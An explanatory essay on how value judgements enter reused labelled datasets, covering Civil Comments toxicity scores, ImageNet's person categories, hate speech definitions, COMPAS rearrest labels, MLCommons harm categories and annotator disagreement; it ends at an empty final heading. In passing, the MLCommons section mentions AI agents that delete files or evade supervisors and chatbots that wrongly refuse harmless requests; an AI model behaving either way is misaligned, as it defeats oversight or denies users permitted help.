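# Values embedded in reused labelled datasets and their effects on AI safety research

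## What a labelled dataset is and how values enter it

A labelled dataset is a collection of items, such as texts or images, each with a category or score attached. In machine learning, a program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels, and its developers then test it on labelled items that were not used in training. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, use labelled datasets to filter harmful text, train chatbots and compare models. Labels are expensive to make, so researchers often reuse labels that other people made for another purpose. They then also adopt the decisions behind those labels, including decisions about what behaviour people should have to tolerate from one another.

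### From a comment to a label

Civil Comments hosted reader comments for news websites. When it closed in 2017, it released about 1.8 million of them for research. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies, sponsored the labelling. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, describes the dataset on a page titled *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. The first training example on that page is a comment from September 2015 that begins "This is so cool" and ends "Really great idea, well done!" Its published toxicity score is 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on answers from four annotators, the people (or, in some datasets, models) who assign labels.

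Turning that comment into that number takes several decisions. One is the choice of construct, the idea that the label should capture. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the paper in which Jigsaw introduced the dataset, defines a remark as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would make someone want to leave a conversation. It also describes toxicity as "inherently complex and subjective". Because the definition depends on manners and the wish to leave, an angry reply to a courteous argument for a cruel policy might count as toxic when the argument itself might not.

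Annotators cannot apply a construct directly, so they need an operationalisation, a concrete procedure that stands in for the idea. Here it was the instruction "Rate the toxicity of the comment" (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023) and a scale from "Not Toxic" to "Very Toxic" (*Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, 2024). According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, annotators who rated a reply did not see the comment it answered. They therefore had to judge retorts and jokes by the wording alone.

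A classification scheme is a dataset's set of categories and the rules for assigning them. This scheme has toxicity and six other categories: severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. Another 24 columns record whether a comment mentions a particular identity, such as Muslim or female, but annotators filled these in for only about 450,000 comments, which don't include the one from 2015. The scheme has no separate category for remarks that are condescending but not insulting, or for false remarks.

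Aggregation turns several annotators' answers into one label. Jigsaw used the share of annotators who found a comment toxic, so seven out of ten became 0.7. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, this was meant to let models predict how likely an individual is to find a comment toxic. But Jigsaw also ran a contest on the data, in which it counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. A comment was therefore labelled toxic if two of four annotators found it toxic, but not if four of ten did.

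Such a label becomes a study's ground truth when the study treats it as correct, whether to train a model or to score one. Quite different kinds of record can serve as ground truth. In a later contest, Jigsaw used annotators' choices of which of two comments was more toxic, with no absolute verdict on either. The record of the 2015 comment also contains a second possible ground truth, a field named "rating" with the values "rejected" and "approved". This friendly comment has a toxicity score of zero, but its rating is the code for "rejected", and nothing on the card explains who rejected it or why. A study that used that field as its ground truth would train on a very different verdict on the same words.

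### What safety researchers do with the labels

The most direct use of a labelled dataset is to train a classifier, a model that assigns labels to new items. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) describes a model as a very complex formula and training as adjusting its variables until the output matches the desired output. For a classifier, the desired output is the label. With a cut-off score, the classifier becomes a filter, which can remove text before another model trains on it or block a chatbot's reply before a user reads it.

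Developers also train chatbots on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses and a record of which one an annotator chose. They often use this data to train a reward model to score the chosen response higher, then adjust the chatbot towards responses that score well. The annotators' preferences therefore shape the chatbot's behaviour in situations that no annotator saw.

The remaining use is as a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare models. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) observe in *Bringing the People Back In* that once a field accepts a benchmark as its standard, researchers come to treat a better score on it as progress. Doubtful labels are hard to notice in a benchmark because a model whose answer differs from the label is marked wrong, and the error appears to be the model's.

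### Mistakes, sampling bias and value choices

People who call a dataset "biased" may have quite different faults in mind, and the remedies differ too.

A labelling mistake is a label that breaks the scheme's own rules. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) reports that after annotators had finished labelling images for PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition contest, an organiser checked each annotation for omitted objects. An annotator who overlooked a parked bicycle, for example, made a mistake and would presumably admit it on seeing the picture again. Rechecking corrects most errors of this sort.

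Sampling bias can mislead even when every label is correct. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Dixon and colleagues that words for queer identities were disproportionately associated with toxic text in a toxicity dataset. People who attack gay people online use the word "gay", and if the dataset has few ordinary comments containing it, a classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

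Borkan and colleagues devised several measures to detect this. One of them takes a random non-toxic comment *x* that mentions the group and a random toxic comment *y* from the rest of the data, and computes the probability that the classifier's score *s* puts them in the right order:

P( *s*(*x*) < *s*(*y*) )

A value of 1 means that the classifier never ranks a harmless comment about the group above a toxic comment that is not about the group. Lower values suggest that it mistakes harmless comments about the group for toxic ones. The measure relies on the labels to identify harmless comments, and Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume reliable labels and that this assumption fails in some uses. The measure can therefore reveal a skew that the classifier picked up from the sample, but not a bias in the labels themselves.

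A value choice is a decision on which competent people disagree because they weigh things differently. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had a contractor recruit three pools of American annotators aged 18 to 35: people who identify as African American, as LGBTQ, and as neither. Candidates had to get at least 75% of 50 screening questions right, and the researchers left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening so as not to impose a correct answer. The pools then rated the same comments, many of which mention these groups, and the annotators' identity made a statistically significant difference to the ratings.

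Carelessness is a poor explanation for the gap, since everyone had passed the same test. Differences in values may not fully explain it either. Goyal and colleagues point out that members of a group may recognise that a phrase is hostile when outsiders find it innocent, which is a difference in knowledge, and that outsiders may take offence at words that members use harmlessly among themselves. Whatever the mix of causes, adding annotators from the same pool would not close the gap, and averaging across pools would only settle how much each group counts.

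Labels can also carry the values of people other than the annotators. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. They found that clients turned their needs into instructions, and annotators applied categories they had no part in choosing. The study covered only two companies, which the researchers picked partly because a clear hierarchy would make decisions easier to trace. Still, the finding makes it harder to tell from the labels alone whose values they reflect, because careful annotators who fully agree may be reproducing a value choice that somebody else made.

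### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists and historians studied categories in this way before machine-learning researchers did. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally the boxes follow consistent principles, never overlap and cover everything, but no working system it examines met these conditions. One of the book's main cases is the official classification of causes of death. British records for 1650 list 696 deaths from being "aged", nine from grief and seven from starvation, which had a single heading. By 1930 the official scheme treated an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide, so the category assigned blame as well as a cause.

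Bowker and Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They also observe that categories in daily use are ordinarily invisible. People tend to notice them when they break down or somebody contests them.

Denton and colleagues applied this approach to machine learning by proposing a history of benchmark datasets. They ask how makers describe and justify their decisions, what circumstances datasets arise from, how some datasets become authoritative, and how people in the field collect and label data day to day. They propose to read the documentation, interview makers and observe work in laboratories. Their central claim is that datasets function as infrastructure. Other work depends on them, users stop noticing them, and the many judgements that went into them become invisible after release. Because the paper sets out a research programme, this claim is still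 a hypothesis, illustrated with examples but not yet measured.

In a survey of research on both images and language, Paullada and colleagues find that researchers widely fail to recognise that annotation is interpretation. When one team rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by its original documented procedure, the new version had different statistical properties, largely because of how the team combined several annotations into one label. The survey also describes diabetes data that the US National Institutes of Health collected from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community on the Gila River reservation. Machine-learning researchers have since used those data thousands of times as a practice exercise, often for algorithms unrelated to diabetes.

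### What makers of image datasets value

Scheuerman and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on the plan for a history of benchmarks, took up its question about how dataset makers justify their decisions. They sampled papers for each kind of task from a collection of 50,694 computer vision papers. Using these papers, their references and an existing list of face datasets, they identified 487 datasets. They then selected the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and a stratified sample of 100 others. Of these 113 datasets, which had 114 associated publications, 47 were of faces, 25 were of bodies and 41 were unrelated to the human body.

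The researchers coded the documentation for 95 variables, such as who did the labelling and whether the data were still available. They then read line by line the statements in which dataset makers expressed what they thought was important, and grouped these into themes. The first author did most of the coding. Each author also coded five of the others' datasets as a check, but the team did not calculate a formal measure of agreement, reasoning that the coding required interpretation that people could dispute.

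They conclude that the makers favoured four values, each at the expense of another:

| Favoured | Neglected | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Of 100 datasets with human subjects, 5 mentioned an ethics board or its equivalent |
| Universality | Context | Makers claimed complete coverage but rarely discussed where images of objects came from |
| Impartiality | Positionality (openness about one's own standpoint) | Of 63 publications that used human annotators, 5 reported the annotators' demographics |
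| Work on models | Work on data | Of 114 publications, 97 presented a new algorithm; on average 41% of a paper's paragraphs described the dataset |

The counts are more reliable than the interpretation. If a paper doesn't mention annotators' pay, its authors may have been indifferent to it, or reviewers may have wanted the space for the algorithm. Scheuerman and colleagues themselves point to such incentives. Their sample also covers only images and video. They expect the same values in other branches of machine learning but recommend studying each separately, so for safety datasets their result is only a guide to where to look.

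### Is it a criticism to find values in a dataset?

Labelling requires categories, and someone has to choose them. Bowker and Star call favouring one viewpoint "inescapable" and not in itself bad. If every dataset contains values, finding them in a particular dataset does not tell us anything about its quality. Scheuerman and colleagues, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, also hold that values are part of all science and need not make it less reliable.

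A critic can object to a choice that users cannot see, or one that they carry into work it was not made for. Civil Comments illustrates both. Its Hugging Face card has only placeholders in the entries for the annotation process and the annotators' identity. Published accounts differ even on how many people rated each comment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* gives the number as ten, while VentureBeat's report gives it as three to ten.

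*Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) reused these labels, counting a comment as cyberbullying if it had any one of six, including "obscene" and "sexual explicit". The annotators had originally been instructed to judge toxicity. A dirty joke aimed at nobody would therefore count as cyberbullying in the new study, even though the annotators were right to mark it obscene.

A dataset can also meet this standard. Scheuerman and colleagues commend a fish image dataset designed for use in fisheries, and a face dataset whose makers acknowledge the limits of their two gender categories and disclose that a dermatologist supplied the ground truth labels. Both datasets contain value choices, but their makers make those choices openly and tie them to a stated use.

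This reply does not answer every complaint. In 2020 the organisers of a German language-processing contest asked entrants to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades, using short texts the students had written. The organisers were open about this aim, and the labels were used for the task they were offered for. Paullada and colleagues still object, because the task assumes that such texts contain enough information to predict IQ and that IQ is a relevant thing to measure about a person. Fuller documentation would not resolve their objection, which is to the choice of task.

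## How the choice of categories carries a judgement

The makers of a dataset decide which categories exist, what each one includes, and which observable feature will stand in for the construct they want to measure, all before annotators see any items. Annotators rarely get to revise these decisions. For example, annotators asked to find pictures of a "loser" have no way to reject the category, even though they can reject individual pictures.

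### ImageNet's categories of people

ImageNet holds about 14.2 million photographs under 21,841 categories. Its makers took the categories from WordNet in 2009, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a paper by members of the ImageNet team. WordNet is a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. For each noun, the ImageNet team downloaded pictures from search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. A worker saw one category at a time, with its WordNet definition, and clicked every picture that fitted.

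A dictionary needs an entry for "failure" meaning a person, because English speakers use the word that way. Once that entry became an ImageNet category, it implied that some photographs show a person who is a failure. WordNet's "person" branch supplied 2,832 categories. In 2009 the ImageNet team removed any whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but this left the insults that WordNet's compilers had not marked.

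The best-known criticism of these categories is *Excavating AI*, published in September 2019 by Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Paglen, an artist. They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a photograph doesn't show academic rank. Crawford and Paglen argue that politics enters such a dataset at every level: the hierarchy, the individual categories and the label on each picture. The hierarchy, for instance, divided adult human bodies into only male and female, and placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was itself under "sensualist".

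They picked these examples for their effect, and the essay does not estimate how many of the categories are objectionable. Most research also used only the 1,000 categories of ImageNet's annual contest, three of which are people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. ImageNet's own team, Yang and colleagues, counted the objectionable categories in a review they had started a year earlier, and posted their first results two days before the essay appeared. Twelve graduate students from four countries marked a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, like a slur, or "sensitive", meaning that it could offend when misapplied, like a religion or a sexual orientation. Crowd workers then rated each remaining category from 1 to 5 for how easily the word calls up a mental image, and the team advised against training on any that scored below 4.

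| "Person" categories in ImageNet | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Judged unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Judged safe but too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both steps | 158 | 133,697 |

The ImageNet team (2021) announced that it had removed the rejected categories from the full dataset. The announcement gives the number as 2,702, although the review's figures add up to 2,674.

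The review replaced old judgements with new ones. It classed "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as unsafe and "vegetarian" as safe. "Daughter" scored 5, the maximum, for how easy it is to picture, although a photograph can show only that someone is female. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters with a daughter pictured her. They also warn that "safe" describes only the word, and that inferring the label from a photograph may still be impossible or unethical.

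A classifier's success also does not show that a category makes sense. When the team trained one on 143 of the safe categories, it was right 63.8% of the time on the easily pictured ones and 53.0% on the rest. Yet it reached 89% on "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, workers had approved them, and the classifier had learned their distinctive colours.

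Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined the 158 categories of people kept in the cleaned version of ImageNet. They found that "rapper" contained only pictures of Black men, and that "stranger" describes a relation that no photograph can show. They also looked at 65 models in a popular library of image models, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Twenty of the models came after the cleaned version, but only one of the 65 used it.

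The Art Newspaper (2019) quotes a statement in which Crawford and Paglen welcomed the planned removal but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would settle the deeper issues. They object to sorting people by appearance at all, so deleting the insulting labels does not address their objection. Yang and colleagues reply, in effect, that whether such sorting is acceptable depends on its use, and give the example of recognising swimmers to keep them safe. The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. "Swimmer" describes something a person is visibly doing, whereas "kleptomaniac" judges their character, and Yang and colleagues themselves wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". Limiting the categories to visible activities would address much of the criticism, though not the complaint that nobody asked the people in the pictures.

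### Where hate speech begins

A team can delete the category "loser" from an image dataset, but a hate speech dataset needs the category "hate speech", so its makers have to decide what counts. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive text in 36 languages. Only 41 had their own definition, while 71 adopted an earlier one and 23 gave none. Of the definitions, 60% specified the basis of the hate, such as the target's identity or group, 47% divided it into subtypes, and 36% referred to intent. A remark that unintentionally demeans a group could therefore count as hate speech in one dataset but not in another.

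Wang and colleagues explain this variety using the German sociologist Max Weber's concept of an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture of a messy phenomenon such as capitalism. It is neither an average nor a standard of perfection. A scholar builds it by stressing the features that matter for a particular question and suppressing others, so it always depends on the scholar's point of view. On this account, every definition of hate speech is an ideal type and is bound to leave something out. For instance, antisemitic conspiracy theories often contain no slurs and rely on coded claims about global control, and earlier definitions did not cover such covert hate.

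Weber also distinguished four motives for action: calculation, conviction, emotion and habit. Wang and colleagues use these to show that hateful remarks can have different motives. A politician may attack a minority to win votes, while casual misogyny may be just habit in some communities. This is an interpretation of how people built the datasets; the survey did not test whether classifiers trained on them behave differently.

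An invented sentence shows what a border does: "Men make bad nurses, and hospitals shouldn't hire them."

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) looked for what laws, platform policies and scholarly definitions of hate speech have in common, and arrived at two necessary conditions: the text targets someone for a protected characteristic, and it conveys hostility or contempt. A negative generalisation can be enough to meet the second condition, though they place demeaning generalisations at the mild end of hate speech. The sentence demeans people for their sex, so it would count as hate speech.

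MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has a definition written for chatbots. It covers responses that "express hatred, incite violence, or promote discrimination based on protected attributes", as given in *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026). If a chatbot produced the sentence, its call not to hire men would bring it under this definition too.

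According to Girón and colleagues, legal definitions often centre on incitement, especially to violence or crime. The sentence contains no call for either, so such a definition would not cover it.

Removing the second half of the sentence moves the label again, because what remains is a low opinion of male nurses with no call to act on it:

| Definition | "Men make bad nurses, and hospitals shouldn't hire them" | "Men make bad nurses" |
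|---|---|---|
| Protected target and demeaning content | Hateful | Hateful |
| Hatred, incitement to violence or promotion of discrimination | Hateful | Probably not |
| Incitement to violence or crime | Not hateful | Not hateful |

Annotators who fully agreed on what the sentence means would still give it different labels. Under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, they would also have to judge whether it would make someone leave the conversation.

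The structure of a labelling scheme also affects which labels a text can receive. Of the 135 datasets, 54 arrange their labels in a hierarchy, and 43 of these begin with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is hateful. A text that gets a "no" is never given a finer label, even if one might have fitted well. Definitions also change over time. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic speech, so a dataset that follows a platform's rules reflects them as they stood on one date.

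Girón and colleagues cite earlier research finding that classifiers often do much worse on hate speech datasets other than the one they were trained on. Two reasons are that datasets define hate speech differently and that classifiers rely on keywords, so the size of the drop does not by itself show how far the definitions disagree.

### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

People can agree on what to measure and still have no way to observe it. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. To investigate whether it was biased against Black defendants, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica took people whom the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data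 Revisited* (2019), the resulting dataset became perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether models treat groups of people unequally.

Researchers typically use the data to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Since nobody has a record of every crime, the label says whether the police arrested the person again. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that this substitution introduces an error that differs by race, because policing does. The relation between the two is:

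P(rearrest) = P(reoffence) × P(arrest | reoffence) + P(no reoffence) × P(arrest | no reoffence)

Suppose that 40% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and that the police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first, three quarters in the second, and no one who hasn't reoffended. A dataset that uses rearrest as its label for reoffending would then show rates of 20% and 30%. A model that predicted these labels perfectly would rate people from the second neighbourhood as 1.5 times as dangerous on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A fairness test that compares predictions with labels would not detect this error.

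These numbers are invented, and the true ones are unknown. Some researchers had proposed arrests for violent crime as an unbiased measure, but Bao and colleagues cite evidence that these also vary with race. Asking people about their own offences gives a better measure, but still an incomplete one. Similar tools often predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The law allows detention to prevent flight, but the data include any missed hearing, even when the person missed it because of work or transport. A text message reminder might help in those cases, but a label that groups them with flight hides this.

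Bao and colleagues draw several conclusions about using such data as a benchmark:

- A good score shows only that a method does well on rearrest. They cite a study in which enforcing fairness on labels with group-dependent errors could reduce both accuracy and fairness, as judged by the true labels.
- Statistical correction is difficult, because estimating the error in the labels requires some true labels to compare them with.
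- Even with perfect labels, a fair algorithm would not guarantee fair decisions. Judges can ignore its advice, and local authorities choose what counts as "high-risk". One study found that the predicted chance of rearrest for people in that group ranged from 10% to 42% across tools.
- Anyone who repeats an earlier experiment may also take over its values, such as whether a past conviction should still count when the act is no longer a crime.

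They go on to question whether a benchmark for something like criminal justice can be beneficial at all.

The dataset also contains an ordinary mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* reports that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who were not rearrested but forgot to apply it to those who were. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders, and researchers had apparently used them without checking. Anyone can correct this by reprocessing the records, but the corrected dataset would still record arrests rather than crimes.

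Researchers still use COMPAS despite the criticism. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the concerns and concedes that the dataset has no reliable ground truth, but reports results on it because the earlier method it improves on used the same data. It presents these results only as a technical comparison, which is a fair defence of the narrow claim that one method meets a mathematical condition better than another on a given set of labels. But the results also give later researchers something else to compare with, and so another reason to use COMPAS. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* credits the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but repeats others' advice not to demonstrate new methods with it.

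### Where chatbot harm lists come from

A harm taxonomy sorts harmful content or behaviour into categories. Researchers who test chatbots need one to decide which requests to try, and AI companies already had something similar in their usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. JailbreakBench, for instance, aligned its 100 test behaviours with OpenAI's usage policies (Stepanov and Smechov, *Opir*, 2026).

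Other lists are based more on experience. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) reviewed a number of them and found that almost all draw on practitioners' work with safety problems, earlier research and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. All were also top-down, meaning that their makers defined the categories first and then found or wrote prompts to match. If nobody thinks of a harm at the start, no prompt tests for it. The alternative is to let testers name the harms they come across and standardise the names afterwards.

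The list of categories that others now most often treat as a standard comes from MLCommons. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe how it was made in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. A few of them did most of the drafting over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group that met weekly. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets, about as many research and policy papers, and the community guidelines of more than ten industry trust and safety teams. They also interviewed 12 experts from civil society. Company rules therefore entered the list directly through the guidelines, and probably also through the older taxonomies.

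To be included, a category had to meet at least one of three criteria: wide international recognition as a crime, a heightened risk to society, or a heightened risk to individuals. This produced 13 categories. The full version, *AILuminate* (2025), has 12, in three groups:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
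- nonphysical hazards: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, intellectual property and defamation
- contextual hazards, which depend on the situation: specialised advice (such as unqualified medical advice) and sexual content

Elections was the category that disappeared. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) also left it out of their scheme for small safety classifiers, explaining in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* that this part of the standard is still unstable.

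Deciding where each category ends also involves judgement. The 2024 version of the benchmark allowed a chatbot to describe a violent crime but not to encourage, enable or endorse one. It did not count purely emotional abuse as violence or speeding as a crime. It classed prostitution as a sex-related crime, even though the benchmark was meant for Western Europe and North America, and prostitution is legal in Germany and the Netherlands.

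Intellectual property and defamation each have a category, while bullying unrelated to a protected characteristic has no obvious place. One would expect this pattern if companies' legal exposure had shaped the list, but it is not proof, since copyright and reputation also matter to the people whose rights are at stake.

A larger omission is harmful action by AI systems. Vidgen and colleagues open by naming biological warfare and rogue AI agents as existential threats, but they include a category for weapons and none for rogue agents. The categories apply to the text of a response, so they can miss an agent that deletes files or evades its supervisors without writing anything objectionable.

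The 2024 version also scored only unsafe answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would have passed. Its makers recognised that a chatbot may wrongly refuse harmless requests and that this can restrict free expression, but they lacked the resources to test for such refusals. Stepanov and Smechov address this problem in their category scheme, which has 996 labels, including some for harmless content on sensitive subjects, such as replies to hate speech or advice on defending computers. The scheme also has top-level categories for manipulated information, attacks on AI systems and unfair bias, none of which has its own heading in the MLCommons list.

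### One shared list or several

The argument for a shared list of categories is that it makes results comparable. Guard models, classifiers that judge whether a request to a chatbot or its response is unsafe, differ widely in their categories. Stepanov and Smechov report that Meta's first Llama Guard had six and that WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 13. da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that verdicts from a home-made taxonomy cannot be compared across systems or cited. They could not score WildGuard and two other guard models against their own because the category schemes did not match. Meta has since adopted the MLCommons categories for Llama Guard 4.

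A shared list of categories can also reveal differences that separate lists would hide. Abdelnasser and colleagues' benchmark has 8,270 human-verified harmful prompts under the 12 MLCommons categories, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Because the categories stayed fixed, the researchers could see whether a model became less safe in a dialect such as Moroccan Arabic, and for which harms. A model's results in Modern Standard Arabic did not predict how much its results would change in a dialect, or in which direction.

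The same study also offers some support for the opposing case. Abdelnasser and colleagues point out that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health, religion and honour indirectly, and that most safety work for Arabic derives from English. Their benchmark can show that a listed harm goes undetected in dialect, but it cannot identify harms missing from the list. Vidgen and colleagues wrote their categories for English, relying on international norms in the hope that the categories would apply more widely. They say that this still needs testing.

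Wang and colleagues argue more generally against standardisation. An earlier survey of hate speech datasets, by Poletto and colleagues, had called for shared frameworks. Wang and colleagues reply that a framework should fit the purpose of its dataset, because no single breakdown of hate speech captures all of it. A forum moderator who wants a civil discussion and a court that may punish a speaker have good reasons to define hate speech differently.

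Researchers who support a shared list of categories may still change it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argued for the standard but reduced its 12 categories to seven, partly because public data on some hazards were too sparse. They merged hate speech with defamation and added leaks of confidential corporate information, which they say no public standard covers.

A single list of harm categories is easiest to justify where almost everyone agrees about the harm. Vidgen and colleagues observe that a chatbot should hardly ever justify violence or supply child abuse material in any setting. Little is lost by using a common test for these harms. For hate, defamation, sexual content and medical advice, the right place to draw the line depends on the country and the use, so a common score partly measures how closely a model matches the line that one working group drew. Several lists, or a common core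 with local additions, would suit these categories better, though they would make scores somewhat harder to compare.

Researchers may also keep using a dataset they know is flawed so that they can compare their results with older ones, as happened with COMPAS. MLCommons has tried to prevent this by planning frequent updates and requiring anyone who publishes results from a superseded version to mark them as obsolete. But each update that changes the boundary of a category makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

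## How annotators' disagreements are turned into one label

After a dataset's makers choose the categories, annotators often disagree about how to apply them to an item. Most uses of a dataset need one label per item, so the makers must combine several answers into one. They recruit annotators, write instructions, collect labels, measure how far the annotators agree, and combine the labels. A different choice at any of these steps can change the final label, even if every annotator works carefully.

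### Recruiting annotators

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use only three to five annotators per item. With so few annotators, a label depends heavily on who they are. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that dataset makers tend to treat annotators as interchangeable. They select people for speed, past accuracy and low disagreement with others, which can exclude dissenters before annotation begins. Most annotation platforms also require a desktop computer, but about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone.

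Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how annotators' beliefs affect their labels. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, and to answer questions about their own attitudes. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the five anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did political conservatives (−0.44). Those who believed that hate speech does harm rated them as more racist (0.53).

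The annotators' own race made less difference. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators 3.59. The researchers expected white annotators to be harsher on another five posts, written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, but found no significant difference. A follow-up closer to ordinary practice used 173 annotators and 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, but the annotators' race again had no effect. A dataset maker who balances the pool by race may therefore still end up with annotators whose beliefs lean one way.

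Knowing an annotator's education or politics does little to help predict that person's label for a given request. For *PluriHarms*, a dataset about requests to chatbots, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers let the traits interact, while the content of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that they chose requests that differ greatly in harmfulness, which limits how much traits could explain.

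### Writing the instructions

Instructions can change the labels annotators give to the same items. Sap, Card and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They took two collections of tweets that researchers widely used to train hate speech classifiers, and used software to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with "abusive" in another of about 100,000.

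A classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. Because the existing labels serve as ground truth, these rates leave out any harmless tweets in the dialect that the original annotators had marked as offensive. Toxicity scores from deployed systems show a similar skew.

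A correlation could also arise because the tweets in the dialect really were ruder, particularly as the makers of the smaller collection had found tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They showed 1,351 tweets to separate groups of annotators, with five annotators per tweet in each group, and asked whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, the answers were:

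| What annotators were told | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dialect or race | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| The tweet's dialect, as a clue to the author's race | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| To consider the author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Without information about dialect, only 26.9% of answers said the tweet was offensive to the annotator personally. The experiment does not show which answers were right. Some annotators may have realised they had misread a friendly phrase, while others, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the annotators were white.

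Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset makers should choose in advance between two approaches to annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the makers write one rule and annotators apply it whether or not they agree with it. A social media company needs labels of this kind to train a classifier that enforces its content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views, as in a detailed opinion survey, which is what a researcher needs to study how people differ over hate speech.

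To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets from the smaller of the two collections that Sap and colleagues had examined. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every annotator labelled all 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
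| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement. The detailed guidelines produced close agreement among annotators. The short definition did not, and the annotators who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave their personal views, apparently because they used their own judgement despite being asked to apply criteria.

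### What later users lose

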